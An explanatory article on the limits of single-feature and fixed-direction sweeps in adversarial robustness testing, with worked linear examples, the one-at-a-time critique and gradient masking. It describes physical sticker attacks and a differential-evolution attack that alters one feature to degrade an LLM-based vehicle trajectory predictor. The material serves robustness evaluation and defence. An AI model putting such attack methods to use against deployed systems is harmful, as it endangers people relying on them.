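# What single-feature and fixed-direction sweeps miss in adversarial robustness testing

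## What a robustness test measures and what a sweep is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes, and a robustness test tries to measure that resistance. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and describes 2004 work on fooling spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that these networks are still far less robust than human vision.

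Road signs are the usual everyday example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. A driver would still see a stop sign, but the image classifier under attack labeled it "Speed Limit 45". The attack worked in every photograph from the lab and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Newer networks have the same weakness. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) taped two printed bars over about 19% of a Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances. Four networks with standard training classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases.

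Production cars are harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations, but they worked every time against certain functions. One likely reason for the failures is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach.

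### Threat models, budgets and norms

Whether the stickered stop sign counts as a failure depends on what the test let the attacker do. Evaluators describe this in a threat model, which specifies the input features the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They explain that the threat model has to come first because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

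In the road-sign case, the goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The attacker can cover part of the sign but has no control over the trees behind it. Attackers vary most in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, as Eykholt and colleagues did. A black-box attack only sends inputs and reads outputs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) assumes a black-box attacker who may place one or two plain stickers at the same spot on every sign. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' tests knows even less, and must design the sticker against a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the car. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box".

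Carlini and colleagues advise testing against a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that a design will not stay secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the threat model allows. Stating it requires a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. Suppose an input has three features and the attacker changes them by 3, 0 and −4. The four norms in common use give four different sizes for this change. The last column describes what an attacker tends to do when keeping each norm small, following *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016).

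| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, 0, −4) | What an attacker who keeps it small tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the features that changed | 2 | Change few features, each by any amount |
| L1 | Add up the absolute changes | 7 | Change few features and limit the total |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 5 | Spread smaller changes over more features |
| L-infinity | Take the largest absolute change | 4 | Change everything by the same small amount |

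The choice of norm matters a good deal for sweeps. Under L-infinity, the changes (0, 0, −4) and (4, 4, −4) both have size 4, so moving one feature to its limit still leaves every other feature free to move by its full limit. Under L1, the same changes have sizes 4 and 12, and an attacker with a budget of 4 can use all of it on one feature.

Typical budgets are small. RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour photographs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most 8. The budget is meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Stickers fit an L-infinity budget badly because they change a patch of pixels by a lot and the rest not at all. An L0 budget is a closer fit. Carlini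 and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly but defend them as precise enough to test against.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change within the budget. If Δ is the set of these changes, an input x with true label y counts only if the model returns y on x + δ for every δ in Δ.

A result typically takes the form "90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 under L-infinity". *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that such a figure doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. The figure also covers only one value of the perturbation budget ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against the budget and argue for reporting the whole curve, because two models' curves can cross, so their ranking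 can depend on the chosen ε.

Nobody can test every image within the budget. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up to 8 whole steps either way, it has 17 possible values, and the budget contains about 10 to the power 3,780 different images. Croce and colleagues also note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in all cases) even for networks with a single layer.

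Random sampling can miss failures that an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random, could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A test of a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails.

An attack is any procedure that searches for a change within the budget that makes the model fail. If it finds one, that proves the model can fail on that input, since anyone can feed the altered input to the model, see the wrong answer and check that the change was within the budget. An unsuccessful attack shows only that this search found no failure, and there may still be one among the changes it didn't try.

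Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because an attack tries only some of the changes in Δ, and a model that survives those may fail on others. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly without an attack. A weak attack breaks 30 of those, so the evaluator reports 65%. A better attack then breaks 25 of the remaining 65, and the figure drops to 40%. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the true value could be lower still. Further searching can only lower the figure. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks give a tighter bound but generally require more computation.

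As Scionis and colleagues observe, a high score may therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that a model may withstand a suboptimal attack and still be easy to fool with a better one. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, and stronger attacks have then broken them. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in running them. A model can also cause the search to fail without being robust, for example through gradient masking, where its local slope does not point towards nearby failures.

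Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though it is often far below the true value. For small enough models, exact search can find the true value.

### Two kinds of sweep

A sweep is an attack with a short, fixed list of changes to try. The single-feature sweep varies one feature over its range while all the others keep their original values, then resets it and goes on to the next:

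```
for each feature i:
    for each allowed value v of feature i:
        z = copy of x              # all other features as in the original
        z[i] = v
        if model(z) ≠ y: record failure (i, v)
```

The fixed-direction sweep picks one direction in the space of inputs and tries one or more step lengths along it:

```
choose a direction d               # once, and never again
for each step length t within the budget:
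    if model(x + t·d) ≠ y: record failure at t
```

The direction can be any at all, such as a random one or one that leads from one picture towards another. The best-known choice uses the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error grows as each feature increases. The Fast Gradient Sign Method moves every feature by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that a user can then look for a smaller ε that still fools the model. The result may not be the smallest possible change, because the search only tries changes along one direction.

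A single-feature sweep never produces a joint perturbation, meaning a change to two or more features at the same time. A fixed-direction sweep can change all features together, but only in one fixed proportion. With the direction (1, 1, −1), it can reach (2, 2, −2) but not (2, −2, 2) or (2, 2, 0). For a CIFAR-10 image, the single-feature sweep covers 3,072 lines through the original input, and the fixed-direction sweep covers one. The budget also allows perturbations that lie off these lines, so the upper bound from either sweep may be very loose.

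### A sweep is not a coordinate search

People often confuse the single-feature sweep with another procedure that also changes one feature per step. A coordinate search keeps its useful changes and builds on them:

```
z = copy of x
repeat:
    try every single-feature change to z within the budget
    if none lowers the model's score for y: stop
    make the best change and keep it in z
    if model(z) ≠ y: record failure z and stop
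```

Kantchelian and colleagues use a search of this kind against tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Their algorithm changes the single best feature, then the best feature given that change, and so on until the model's prediction flips. The first round, which starts from the original input, is a single-feature sweep. Later rounds test joint perturbations, which a single-feature sweep does not cover.

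A toy model with two yes/no features, a and b, shows how much this matters. Both features are 0 in the original input, and the model answers correctly as long as its score stays above zero.

| Score | Single-feature sweep | Coordinate search, best change first | Coordinate search, one pass, a then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 2a − 2b | Misses: each change alone leaves 1 | Finds a = b = 1, score −1 | Finds a = b = 1, score −1 |
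| 3 − 4ab | Misses: each change alone leaves 3 | Misses: no first change helps | Misses: no first change helps |
| 3 − a − 4b + 3ab | Finds b = 1, score −1 | Finds b = 1, score −1 | Misses: keeps a, and then b = 1 leaves 1 |

In the top row, two modest effects add up, but the sweep undoes the first change before it tries the second. In the middle row, the whole effect is an interaction, the part of a joint perturbation's effect that is not the sum of the effects of its parts. Neither change does anything by itself, so the coordinate search finds no gain to accept. In the bottom row, a coordinate search that works through the features in a set order accepts the change to a for a small gain, and that change then prevents the change to b from breaking the model. The sweep finds this failure because it always starts from the original input.

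A version that compares all features before each move will find a single-feature failure if a sweep over the same values finds one, but it stops there and doesn't list the other vulnerable features. "We changed the features one at a time" could describe any of these procedures, so readers of a test report also need to know which one was used.

### Why evaluators use sweeps anyway

Testers use sweeps mainly because they need relatively few model calls. With n features and k values for each, a single-feature sweep calls the model n × k times per input. For a 28-by-28 grey image, ten values for each of the 784 pixels take 7,840 calls. Trying ten values each for all pairs of pixels takes about 31 million calls, and trying all combinations of all pixels would take 10 to the power 784. A coordinate search that compares all features needs roughly one full sweep for each change it keeps. A fixed-direction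 sweep takes less computation than any of these, because it needs only one call per step length, plus the work of choosing the direction.

Sweeps are also easy to plot. A single-feature sweep gives one curve of the model's score against the feature's value, and a fixed-direction sweep gives one curve for the whole input. Results for two features varied together still fit in a grid. Etim and Szefer tested every combination of sticker width and height from 5% to 50% of the sign, in steps of 5 percentage points, and printed the outcomes as tables of width against height. They needed 100 sizes, where two separate sweeps would have needed 20. With a third or fourth property, such as colour or angle, the results no longer fit on a page.

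The last reason is that the failures are easier to fix. When a single-feature sweep finds a failure, an engineer knows which feature changed the answer and at what value. The engineer can then reject values beyond that point, check the sensor that supplies them, or add training examples in which that feature varies. A failure made up of small shifts in 300 pixels is much harder to act on.

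## Changing one feature at a time

Single-feature tests do find failures in modern systems. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked a language model that predicts how a car on a motorway will move. They changed one number about one nearby vehicle by at most 10%, and the model's typical error in predicting the car's position four seconds ahead rose by 29%.

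### One altered number in a traffic scene

Wang and Liu took Llama2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and trained it further on 100,000 scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The model reads a text description of each scene and predicts where one car will be after one, two, three and four seconds, and whether it intends to keep its lane, move left or move right. The description gives that car's speed, acceleration and recent positions, followed by the type, speed and distance of the nearest vehicle in up to eight directions. In one scene, the vehicle ahead on the left is a car travelling at 85.43 km/h, 103 metres away.

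In this test, a black-box attacker may change one feature of one surrounding vehicle by up to 10%. For the vehicle above, the speed in the text could then be anything from about 77 to 94 km/h. The attacker doesn't change the car's own data, because they come from internal sensors, which are harder to reach than radar or radio messages from other vehicles. Wang and Liu kept to a single feature partly because extensive changes could set off an anomaly detector.

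To choose the feature and the amount, they used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a small population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with five random candidates. Each is a pair of numbers: which feature to change, and by how much.
2. For each candidate, build a "mutant" from three of the others. Take the first and add half the difference between the second and the third. From (feature 4, +6%), (feature 6, −2%) and (feature 2, +4%), the mutant is (feature 6, +3%).
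3. Mix the mutant with the old candidate. Each of the two numbers comes from the mutant with a probability of 90%, and at least one always does.
4. Put the resulting change into the text and run the model. If the prediction gets worse than it was with the old candidate, the new one takes its place.
5. Repeat for up to ten rounds and use the most harmful candidate.

This takes about 55 model calls per scene, five for the starting candidates and five in each round. A full sweep would usually take more, for example 240 with eight neighbours, three features per neighbour and ten values per feature. However, differential evolution tries only some of the possible single-feature changes, so it may miss a more damaging one. Step 2 also does arithmetic on the feature's number, although the numbering is arbitrary, so mutating that half of the pair is little better than a random jump.

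The method comes from the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2019. They used differential evolution to find a single pixel that makes an image classifier misclassify the image when changed, and had high success rates on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. A colour pixel is three numbers, so a one-pixel change can be a small joint perturbation by the definitions used here.

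Wang and Liu tested the trajectory model on 1,000 scenes. They also ran a control in which both the feature and the change were random. Position errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in metres. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that are correct with the share of real manoeuvres that the model recognises.

| Measure | No attack | Random change | One-feature attack |
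|---|---|---|---|
| Position error after 1 second | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After 2 seconds | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| After 3 seconds | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| After 4 seconds | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| F1 score for lane changes | 92 | 91 | 81 |

The attack mainly increased the lateral error, which grew from 0.62 to 0.93 metres at four seconds, while the error along the road grew from 0.78 to 0.86 metres. Without an attack, the model correctly predicted that every car that kept its lane would do so. Under attack, it predicted a lane change for 24% of those cars.

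The random changes did no clear harm. The error at four seconds fell by 4 centimetres, which suggests that differences of that size mean little. Wang and Liu take the contrast as evidence that the optimised search matters. It probably does, but if the control tried only one random change per scene, part of the gap comes from the search having more tries. It would be fairer to compare the search with the worst of 55 random changes.

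With a larger budget, which let the attacker change the feature by up to 30%, the error at four seconds rose to 1.13 metres and the F1 score fell to 72.

Wang and Liu also trained a version of the model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its F1 score fell from 95 to 88 under attack, a smaller drop than the original model's. They suggest that the reasoning makes the model rely on more features, so altering one has less effect. If that is right, a single-feature test will overstate the improvement, because an attacker who can alter several features may still be able to alter all the ones that matter.

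The search records which feature it chose in each scene, so it also produces a ranking of features. It most often chose the speeds of the vehicles ahead, at front left and at front right, and the distances to the vehicles behind and at front left. Wang and Liu propose extra checks on these inputs, but warn that the ranking may not hold when an attacker changes several features together. They think such attacks could be more harmful, but did not test them.

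### What a sweep misses in a linear model

A linear model is the simplest place to see how much a joint perturbation can add. Suppose the model computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers correctly as long as the score is above zero. The weights w tell how strongly each feature counts. The margin M is the score on the original input, so an attacker has to lower the score by M.

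Moving feature i by a distance t lowers the score by |wᵢ| × t, if the attacker moves it in the harmful direction. The feature therefore has to move by M / |wᵢ|. This distance is shortest for the feature with the largest weight, so the best a single-feature sweep can do is

t = M / (largest |wᵢ|).

Now let the attacker move every feature by up to ε, which is an L-infinity budget. The most harmful choice is to move each feature by the full ε, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative. The score then falls by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). No other change within the budget can lower it further, because every term is already at its limit. The joint attack reaches the point of failure at

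ε = M / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The first distance divided by the second equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the largest absolute weight. This ratio lies between 1 and n, the number of features. The next table shows the ratio for three models with 100 features and a margin of 5.

| Weights | Change needed in one feature | Change needed in every feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
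| One weight of 10, 99 of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| One weight of 10, 99 of 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

Suppose the features in the first model run from 0 to 1. No feature can move by the 5 needed to cause a failure, so a sweep that varies each feature alone over its entire range finds no failure and reaches a lowest score of 4. Yet the model fails if all the features together move by slightly more than 0.05 each in the harmful direction, provided each has that much room. This failure involves no interaction between features, because their effects add up exactly.

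The sweep misses little, and the ratio comes close to 1, only when the largest weight is much larger than all the others put together. In the second model, the largest weight is a hundred times as large as any other, but the 99 small weights add up to 9.9, nearly as much as the largest, so a joint attack needs only about half the distance.

Images are at the other extreme because they have so many features. A sweep that ignored the budget could change one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 255 steps. If all values had equal weight, changing 32 of them by 8 steps each would have about the same effect, and an attacker with the usual budget can change all 3,072 by that much.

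A sweep of a linear model contains the information needed to find the joint failure. In the first model, moving any one feature by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.05, or 1% of the margin. A report that gives only the largest drop makes the model look very safe. Adding up all 100 drops gives the correct joint drop of 5, which is the whole margin. In a model with interactions, the sum can be higher or lower than the actual joint drop.

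The gap also depends on the norm. With an L2 budget, the joint change needs a size of M divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For 100 equal weights of 1, that is 0.5, so a single feature has to move ten times as far. With an L1 budget, the single-feature and joint changes need the same size. Each unit of change does the most harm on the feature with the largest weight, so changing that feature alone is the best attack, as long as it has enough room to move.

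### Whether L1 attacks need large single changes

A feature's allowed range can prevent a single-feature change from using the full L1 budget. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, scaled colour values to lie between 0 and 1 and used L1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. One value can change by at most 1, so a single-feature change can use at most a quarter of the CIFAR budget and a twentieth of the ImageNet budget.

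Shirian and colleagues asked how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to individual values. They kept the total budget the same but capped how far any one value could move, and reran three established L1 attacks on six models with standard training, using caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each of the 18 pairings of attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success.

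That cap was 32/255 or lower in every case, with a median of 8/255. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success. Its largest single change shrank by 80%, and its effective support, a count of changed values that gives less weight to small changes, almost tripled. The 97% partly reflects the selection, since the authors chose caps that preserve at least 95%. The small size of the caps is more informative, because at 8/255 an attack that uses the full CIFAR budget has to change at least 128 values.

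Attacks without a cap also spread their changes across many values. One comparison gave an uncapped attack the same total change as its capped version. On CIFAR-10, the uncapped attack had an effective support of about 37 values and the capped one about 90. On ImageNet, the figures were 215 and 1,770. So even when the budget let an attacker concentrate on very few values, successful attacks on these networks changed dozens or hundreds.

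The attack has to apply the cap throughout the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran two attacks without a cap and then cut the largest changes down to 16/255, the success rates on CIFAR-10 were 47% and 4%. When they applied the same cap during the search, both reached 92%. Capping a finished perturbation removes part of its effect, and the search can no longer compensate with changes elsewhere.

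The pattern was less regular in adversarially trained models, whose training included attacked inputs. For two models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, one of the L1 attacks fell below the 95% mark under every cap, so it evidently relied on large individual changes. This is plausible because such training prepares a model more for small changes everywhere than for large changes in a few places. A second attack on the same two models still reached the 95% mark with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the result also depends on the attack.

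All these percentages compare an attack with its own uncapped run, which can be a weak baseline. Against one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run must have missed some of the model's failures.

Shirian and colleagues did not test changes to a single value, so their study does not measure how many failures a sweep would find. After a sweep, engineers may decide to reject inputs in which one feature has moved too far. On models with standard training, such a filter would stop few of the study's attacks.

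### Why small changes may accumulate in a network

Small effects add up exactly in a linear model, but neural networks are not linear, and researchers have several explanations for why small changes accumulate in them. One concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the common assumption that a network represents each concept, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. (They call these concepts features, but they are not the input features that a sweep changes.)

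A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. If it represents 100 concepts as directions, those directions have to overlap, and activating one concept slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.05. Each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.5. This is the same sum as in the linear model, with overlaps in place of weights.

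Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network's units each represent several overlapping concepts, makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how many inputs were active at a time. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training the networks against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool for separating overlapping concepts worked better on adversarially trained versions. That result fits the explanation but does not show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable.

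*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the network has to find the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded by changing the evidence for many classes, including classes that were neither the right answer nor the wrong one. The relative sizes of these changes closely matched those of the best possible attack, calculated from how the features overlap inside the network. In a single-feature sweep of such a network, each of these changes would be tested separately and would have only a small effect.

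Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. Attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in a network with plenty of capacity that may be something other than superposition.

### The one-at-a-time critique

The best-known case against single-feature sweeps comes from sensitivity analysis, a field outside machine learning. It studies how much each uncertain input of a mathematical model, called a factor, contributes to the uncertainty of the output. Many of its users, including climate scientists, engineers and economists, run the model once with every factor at its best estimate, then move one factor at a time away from that point.

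Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, set out a geometric argument against this practice. Scale every factor to run from −1 to 1, so that all the possible combinations fill a square for two factors, a cube for three, and a hypercube for more. The one-at-a-time method moves along the axes from the centre and never reaches the corners. All its points lie inside the largest ball that fits into the cube. With d factors, the ball's share of the volume is

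π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For two factors the share is π/4, or 0.785. For three it is 0.524. For ten it is π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.0025, which leaves 99.75% of the volume outside the ball.

The method covers even less than the ball, because it explores only a cross made of the axes. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology that applies the critique to arguments about the constants of physics, illustrates this with factors that can each be −1, 0 or 1. With two factors, the cross contains five of the nine combinations and leaves out the four corners. With ten factors, by the same count, it contains 21 of 59,049.

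The practice is widespread. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas. According to their abstract, 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. Their table lists 34% of the papers as one-at-a-time and another 25% as unclear or without a sensitivity analysis. Their conclusion gives a range from just over 20% to 65%, depending on how the papers are counted. The low end assumes that every model whose linearity was unclear was linear, but only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model.

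In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a popular account of the argument in UABDivulga, Saltelli compares the method to "a state of total blindness" about how a model behaves when all its inputs can vary. The article's example is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of inputs.

The volumes are correct, but they don't measure how many failures a sweep misses. Any finite set of test points covers zero volume, even a million well-spread ones. A test's usefulness depends on how well we can predict the output at untested points from the results at tested ones. If a model is linear in ten factors, we can work out its output everywhere from a known starting point and ten well-chosen changes, although these points also cover zero volume.

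Whether a sweep finds failures depends more on where they lie than on how much volume it leaves unexplored. Suppose two models each have ten factors ranging from −1 to 1. The first fails whenever factor 1 is above 0.8, which covers 10% of the input space. A sweep from the centre finds this failure when it raises factor 1 past 0.8. The second fails whenever the ten factors add up to more than 4, which covers about 1.3% of the space. A sweep never finds this failure, because moving one factor from the centre brings the sum to 1 at most. The sweep tests the same points in both models, so the unexplored volume cannot explain why it finds one failure and misses the other.

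Sensitivity analysts recommend spreading the test points over the whole space instead. This works well for the second model, where a thousand random points would hit about 13 failures. But if the model fails only when the sum is above 9, only about one combination in 3.7 billion fails, and random points will almost certainly miss the failures too. An attacker who knows that the score depends on the sum would find one by pushing all ten factors up. Sensitivity analysts can overlook such a tiny region because they want to know how a model's output varies over its whole range of inputs, but it matters for robust accuracy, which depends on the worst case.

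The critique also assumes a sweep from a single central point. Saltelli and colleagues accept methods that repeat one-at-a-time changes from many starting points as proper exploration. A robustness test already does something like this, since it sweeps around every image or scene in the test set. That answers much of the objection when the goal is to rank features across a whole data set. It helps little in deciding whether a particular input is safe, because the combinations that matter are within the budget around that input, and sweeps around other inputs rarely reach them.

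Saltelli and colleagues consider the one-at-a-time method adequate for linear models, and it does correctly measure the effect of each factor in them. But a robustness tester who checks only whether any single change caused a failure never adds those effects together. This is why the model with 100 equal weights passes a sweep yet fails under a small joint change.

### What single-feature sweeps do well

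If the threat model lets the attacker change only one feature, a single-feature sweep covers every kind of change the attacker can make. It can test every such change if the features have a limited number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can change to 255 others. Trying all 783,360 changes shows whether any one of them makes the model fail on that image. Wang and Liu describe a realistic case for such a test, an attacker who tampers with one field of one vehicle's data.

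Sweeps are also good at finding a feature the model relies on far too much. The tester can spot a dominant weight immediately, without access to the model's internals. Saltelli and colleagues list easy interpretation as one reason the method is popular.

A sweep is more useful if the tester records how far the score fell for each feature, even when the change caused no failure. The sum of the largest drops that fit within the budget estimates how far a joint perturbation could lower the score. If that sum exceeds the margin, the tester can apply those changes together and run the model once more. A wrong answer on that run is a failure that the sweep alone would have missed.

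## Moving along a fixed direction

A fixed-direction sweep can find the joint failure in the linear model with 100 equal weights if the tester picks the harmful direction. But even if every feature moves by the same amount, there are 2^100 possible directions, because each feature can go up or down.

### Which directions testers choose

The simplest choice is a random direction, which the tester makes by drawing a random number for each feature.

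Another choice is a change with a name, such as lower contrast or more blur. To lower the contrast, the tester moves every pixel towards the same grey:

x(t) = x + t × (g − x)

Here g is a plain grey image and t is the severity. At t = 0.3, the picture has lost 30% of its contrast. Raising t moves the picture along a straight line through the space of images, as does gradually blending a photo with a blurred copy. Increasing the blur radius moves it along a curve, but the tester still varies only one number. These tests make sense when the concern is fog or a badly focused lens.

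To imitate an attacker, testers usually take the direction from the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the change

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is when the true label is y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient. If the gradient is (0.2, −3, 0) and ε is 8/255, the change is (8/255, −8/255, 0).

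The formula assumes that, close to x, the loss behaves much like the score of a linear model, with the slopes in place of the weights. If the model is linear, FGSM finds the worst change within the L-infinity budget with a single gradient. In a neural network the loss is curved, so the change FGSM finds may not be the worst one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to work. One of the networks it tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linearity assumption by dividing lines through the input space into segments on which a network is exactly linear. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more segments than lines in random directions. FGSM can evidently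 cause many errors even where the assumption fails, but the assumption is not reliable.

### Why random directions miss nearby failures

A model's decision boundary is the surface on which its answer changes. The shortest distance from an input to this surface is the size of the smallest change that causes a failure. The boundary is usually much further away along a random direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the difference between these two distances for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

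Moving straight toward the boundary lowers the score as fast as possible. Moving at an angle θ to that path lowers it only cos θ times as fast, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 1/|cos θ|. In a space with d dimensions, the squares of a direction's cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, and the boundary is about √d times as far away along a typical direction as along the shortest path.

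For a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels, 3,072 numbers), the boundary is about 55 times farther away along a random direction than at its nearest point. Suppose the nearest failure is at an L2 distance of 0.5, with colour values between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. A random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about 28, where a typical value has moved by about 128 steps and the picture is mostly noise.

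The factor of 55 is only a typical size. Half of all random directions require moving more than 82 times the shortest distance, and a few require much less. Trying more directions reduces the distance slowly, since even the best of a thousand would probably require about 16 times the shortest distance.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to neural networks, provided the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, so a flatter boundary has a larger radius. For a single random direction, the proof requires a radius at least 5 × d times the shortest distance, which is more than 15,000 times that distance for the small colour image. A further constant makes the condition even stricter.

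The condition is easier to meet for random subspaces. In this version, the attacker gets m random directions and may combine them in any proportions, so there is a search for the worst combination. The boundary is then about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest failure. For 3,072 numbers:

| Random directions the attacker can combine | Distance needed, as a multiple of the shortest |
|---|---|
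| 1 | 55 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 31 (1% of the total) | 10 |
| 307 (10%) | 3.2 |
| 3,072 (all) | 1 |

Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full dimension. The average distances were at most 10% above the prediction. They tested subspaces rather than single directions, and the distances are estimates from a search algorithm. Even so, the close match suggests that the classifiers' decision boundaries are fairly flat.

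They also built a perturbation entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in different sizes and positions. The attacker could combine only about one direction for every 228 dimensions of the image, but that was enough to make the network classify the image as "Pineapple" without visibly changing it.

A network that passes a random-direction test tolerates random noise, which is useful to know if the threat is a poor sensor, but it may still have a failure 55 times closer. That figure doesn't apply to contrast or blur, because those directions aren't random. Changing contrast or blur may happen to expose a weakness in the model, but testers don't choose them by searching for the nearest failure.

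### When the first gradient misleads

Gradient masking can give FGSM a useless direction. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, applies this term to any defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker, for example because it is tiny, noisy or points the wrong way.

Goodfellow's example is a staircase. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network and round every input value up to the next of 255 levels before the network sees it:

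h(x) = ceil(255 × x) / 255

The rounding barely affects the network's answers, but it puts almost every input value on a flat step, where a tiny change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then computes sign(0) = 0 for every feature and tests the unaltered image. The model therefore passes at any ε, even though a change of eight levels survives the rounding and does as much harm as before.

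Goodfellow used the staircase as a counterexample to CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at random points. Those gradients would all be zero, so the score would indicate high robustness. Something similar can happen by accident when a network's internal units saturate and the computer rounds their tiny gradients to zero.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, points out that some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, even when no design feature causes it. Their developers may then believe in good faith that the model is robust.

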